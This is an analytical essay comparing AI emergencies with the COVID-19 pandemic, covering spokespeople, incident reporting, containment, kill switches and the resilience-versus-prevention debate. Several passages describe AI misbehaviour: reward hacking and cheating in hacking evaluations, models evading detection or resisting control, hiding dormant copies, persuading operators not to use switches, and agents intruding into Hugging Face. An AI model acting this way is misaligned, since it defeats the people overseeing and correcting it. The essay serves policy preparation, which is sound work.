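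In Scotland, Nicola Sturgeon led more than 250 briefings. Many Scots thought she was careful and well informed, but opponents accused her of using the briefings to promote independence. Hallett recommended having more people give them. But in Northern Ireland, where the first minister and deputy first minister held joint press conferences, these stopped for about ten weeks after the deputy, Michelle O'Neill, attended a large funeral and the first minister refused to appear with her.

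In an AI emergency in Britain, a minister should announce any order and take responsibility for it. The head of the AI Security Institute could explain what testers know about the model, and the National Cyber Security Centre could tell organisations how to protect themselves. The developer will want to speak too, but the government should not rely on a company to tell the public how dangerous its own product is. The government should choose its spokespeople and their deputies in advance, and agree in writing that the experts may correct a minister who gets the facts wrong.

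## How AI emergencies differ from pandemics

Some lessons of COVID-19, such as the advice about spokespeople, would apply to almost any crisis. But some others are useful for AI only if an AI emergency would resemble a pandemic, and AI researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether it would.

### The 2020 debate

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. "Takeoff" is the rise of advanced AI. By the definition she used, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

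Many researchers hoped that a slow AI takeoff would be safer, because people could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. The lessons officials had learned from SARS did not prepare them for a virus that spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the threat overblown. She thought governments that had neglected cheap precautions against a familiar danger would probably do no better with AI, which is less tangible.

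One commenter agreed that governments had responded badly to COVID-19 but saw important differences between pandemics and AI emergencies. The commenter argued that the causes of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, would probably stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so people could work on them early. Most institutions had taken about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. People could also choose not to release a dangerous AI system, whereas they could not stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna replied that people could at least make pandemics less likely, for example by improving laboratory safety.

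Another commenter thought the pandemic was more like a sudden AI takeoff, because the virus had emerged within months, while gradually improving AI would be as obvious as cars. Krakovna doubted that seeing AI improve gradually would alarm people, since someone whose household robot had never tried to take over the world might conclude that the fears were exaggerated.

### What later events suggest

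The second commenter was right that AI would be hard to miss, and governments have had more than six years since the exchange to prepare. Some used that time to pass incident-reporting laws, but by December 2026 neither Congress nor Britain's Parliament had created a dedicated emergency power over AI. So far this fits Krakovna's expectation that institutions would use only part of their warning time.

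Two months also looks less generous than it did in 2020, given how quickly OpenAI's models beat the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

Some evidence supports the claim that the causes of misalignment persist. In a well-known early example mentioned in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all its hacking evaluations in 2026. This looks like the same kind of failure, which suggests that the problem remains unsolved even though people noticed it early.

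Krakovna later became slightly more hopeful. She wrote in a follow-up comment that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although Britain and Canada banned some travel when Omicron was already spreading locally. OpenAI may also have improved with practice, since it let tests continue after the warnings of summer 2026 but paused its most advanced training in September.

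### A few companies own the source

A health agency can look for a virus, which nobody owns, by testing volunteers, but a frontier AI developer owns both its model and most of the evidence about what the model can do. A legal right to see that evidence is therefore more important than its equivalent was in 2020. Akash Wasil also points out in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, that governments confine dangerous biological research to approved facilities, while the most powerful AI comes from companies with a "move fast and break things" culture.

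Private ownership can also make containment easier. To stop a model that exists only on its developer's computers, officials need the cooperation of a few executives and engineers. Slowing COVID-19 required almost everyone to cooperate, which may be why countries with more trust had fewer infections. Public trust therefore matters less before a model has spread, though it would matter again if officials had to ask thousands of organisations to repair their software.

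*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on someone being in charge. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in 2018, the company immediately suspended its autonomous driving and several states investigated. By contrast, people had copied tools for making deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) thousands of times before any regulator was responsible for them. The researchers estimated that the risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022 and stayed high through September 2025. The estimate is rough because they inferred how widely people used the tools from the tools' popularity on a code-sharing website.

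### Copies, repairs and recalls

A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within minutes, and the change reaches every customer. Health authorities have no comparable control over a virus. If engineers can find and fix the fault, long restrictions may be unnecessary, and the pandemic's lessons about keeping public support through a second year become less relevant.

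Once a developer has published a model's weights, an AI emergency is worse than a pandemic in one respect. A British lockdown that started a week late still reduced infections, although the epidemic was much larger by then. An order not to publish a model's weights could be very valuable if it came before publication, but almost worthless if it came even a day after. This strengthens the case for acting before release. After release, officials have to rely mainly on defences, as they relied on vaccines during the pandemic.

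Epidemics slow down as people become immune, but a downloaded copy of an AI model works as well in its fifth year as in its first. The closest equivalent to immunity is patching software, which stops particular attacks from working.

### Opponents that adapt

Public numerical triggers are less useful against an attacker, or an AI model trying to avoid detection, than against a virus. Germany's 2021 curfews began at a set number of cases, and although the coronavirus evolved, it could not deliberately stay below that number to avoid them. A criminal who knows that an alarm sounds after 100 failed passwords can stop at 99. Officials can still announce who will act and what powers they have, but they should keep some alarm settings secret and change them often.

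*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. If several systems accidentally drive each other into harmful behaviour, disconnecting them should stop it. Engineers can prepare an automatic cut-off, which may have to work faster than people can decide. A system that is resisting control might change tactics, so officials need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from isolating particular computers to shutting down networks.

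An adversary also makes it harder to know when to lift restrictions. In 2020, weeks without cases were good evidence that an outbreak had ended, as long as officials were testing widely. Two weeks without visible activity from a hostile model would be much weaker evidence of safety, because it might leave inactive copies on many devices and restart when officials eased restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to remove the threat before they end containment. The pandemic lesson about planning the exit beforehand matters even more here. Nobody may know in the first hours whether an incident is accidental or hostile, so the first cut-off should work in either case.

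### No equivalent of a death count

Excess mortality allows researchers to compare countries even when their governments counted COVID-19 deaths badly. No similar measure exists for AI harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes inconsistent definitions, categories and reporting, which make it hard to compare even individual incidents. Part of the difficulty is that harms as different as a stolen model, a hospital that cannot use its computers and a false tip to the police cannot be added into a meaningful total.

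Counts of one kind of incident can also mislead. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage, with the collisions that companies must report to California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while California recorded zero to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was 0.12. When they used each source to classify each month's risk level, the results agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

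Even an accurate count needs to be divided by use:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ amount of use

If incidents double while people use a model four times as much, the rate of incidents per use has halved. California can calculate a rate for self-driving cars because companies have to report both incidents and mileage. For most AI systems, outsiders don't know how many incidents occur or how much the systems are used.

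Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts should judge which phase a harm has reached, from "rare" to "endemic", as health agencies did when case counts were unreliable. They tried this by using news reports to identify when the main self-driving companies entered and left California, but the test was not blind because they had already analysed the official record.

The lack of a common measure strengthens the case for mandatory reporting. It also makes it harder to learn from comparing countries after an AI emergency, because a review might be unable to establish which country did best. Governments could partly make up for this by choosing a few specific measures beforehand, such as how many hours hospitals were without their computer systems.

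### What restraint costs

Unlike a virus, AI benefits many people, so restricting it means losing some of those benefits. But restrictions on AI would not always do more harm than lockdowns, which stopped people from working and going to school because the virus spread through those activities. Withdrawing one AI model could cause little disruption if customers can switch to an older one.

Restricting AI will probably become more disruptive. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) says that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than operators can protect against the risks. Restrictions can also leave an existing danger in place. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, banning a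 model that finds software flaws could delay repairs.

These losses strengthen the lesson from the pandemic that emergency measures should be narrow and temporary. They have little effect on the case for cheap preparation, because testing a shutdown procedure takes nothing away from customers.

### Threats without a precedent

Pandemic planners could study past outbreaks, but the worst AI events have never happened, so forecasters have no similar cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They argue that research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. But astronomers had a precise model of the asteroid's path, while forecasts about AI are mostly personal judgements.

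This weakens any lesson that depends on knowing how likely a threat is. But the difference should not be overstated, because British planners had a long record of pandemics to draw on and still prepared for the wrong one. Planning for response capabilities is useful for both pandemics and AI emergencies.

Learning from experience is the harder problem. Health officials and nuclear regulators improved their rules over decades, often after disasters. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that learning by doing may be impossible or too dangerous with AI, because failures could be more severe and leave less time to respond. He proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies record how they would respond to a set of scenarios. A public authority could then spot conflicting plans, or tasks that everyone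 had left to someone else. Companies would have reasons to write vague plans, so he suggests financial penalties for those that fail to act as they promised.

Existing institutions can help more with some AI threats than with others. In the pilot study of capability planning, Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments could already handle parts of a biological attack or cyberattack involving AI, but were much less able to improvise a response to loss of control over AI. If those tentative ratings are right, pandemic institutions would be most useful where AI makes a familiar threat worse.

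### Other comparisons

Other kinds of emergency resemble an AI emergency in ways that a pandemic does not:

| Comparison | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | An opponent who changes tactics when defenders respond | Most malicious software cannot make its own plans |
| Financial crisis | Connected firms that can bring each other down within hours | A central bank can calm a panic by lending money |
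| Nuclear accident | A known site, a licensed operator and automatic shutdown | Nobody can copy a reactor over the internet |
| Air crash | Investigators who find the cause and correct it across a whole fleet | Engineers often can't explain why a model did something |

Financial markets and nuclear plants are good models for an automatic cut-off. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls by 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The pause lets people find out what is happening, and trading then resumes without anyone having to prove that the market is safe. Resuming automatically would be reasonable after a minor AI fault, but not when a model may be evading detection.

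*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biological research as models for AI incident rules, because failures in each could kill thousands of people within months. Researchers have drawn on the nuclear industry for ideas about a single external regulator, liability rules and near-miss reporting, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

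Air-crash investigation is the most attractive comparison and perhaps the hardest to copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, make this point in *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025). After the 1967 Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it. This slightly overstates the problem as of 2026, since investigators did reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. They could establish the sequence of events and fix the barriers without finding the fault in the model.

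No single comparison is good enough for planning. The theft of a model's weights is mostly a cyber incident, while a biological attack planned with AI would become an ordinary epidemic once people were infected.

### Resilience or prevention

If AI emergencies are this hard to predict, governments could focus more on limiting the damage. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on aligning every model or keeping the technology in a few hands. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which would leave time to adapt. They think some of AI's strongest critics make the same mistake as its enthusiasts by assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would overcome every such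 obstacle.

Resilience may no longer be neglected as of late 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But committing money does not by itself give a hospital a tested backup, and Pendleton and colleagues' warning about infrastructure suggests that much of the work remains.

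Yudkowsky and Soares think some failures would leave nobody time to respond. In their view, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy escape attempt that people could learn from. Any earlier disaster would probably come from a weaker system, and companies might use it to justify building more capable AI for defence. They doubt that people would learn even from a clear warning. COVID-19 drew the world's attention to laboratory safety, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that slow institutions will limit AI's effects. It predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant.

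A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree. Let f be the chance that prevention fails, L the harm if it does, and r the share of that harm that resilience would avoid:

expected harm = f × (1 − r) × L

For an attack on hospital software, r could be large, because hospitals can keep backups and install patches. For a superintelligence that has already taken control, r is zero, so only a lower f helps. Kapoor and colleagues mostly have threats like the hospital attack in mind, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with a superintelligence taking control.

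Prevention alone is a poor plan for threats that recur. Mengesha accepts that prevention should come first for existential risks, but notes that even 99% reliability would not guarantee containment. If prevention works 99% of the time and a model has 100 independent chances to cause harm, the chance of at least one failure is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Resilience alone is also a poor plan when a failure allows no recovery.

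Gruetzemacher suggests that resilience could make some of those failures recoverable. Physical switches could let operators cut power to machines even if a model had taken over the machines' software. Better reserves of food and medicine would also make officials more willing to order a severe shutdown. This argument is plausible for a model that still depends on data centres and power lines, provided the model could not persuade operators not to use the switches.

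The incidents of 2026 support relying on resilience for current models. People detected OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, stopped it and changed their procedures. They might not be able to do the same with a much more capable model, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect early failures to look survivable. Still, the reaction was stronger than the "collective shrug" the two had described a year earlier. OpenAI paused some training, and members of Congress introduced bills.

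Governments can act before this argument is settled. Narayanan and Kapoor list several measures that would help whatever happens, including early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour open release of models, which they think would spread defensive ability and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. They acknowledge it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Open release is irreversible, so it deserves a separate decision for each of the most capable models.
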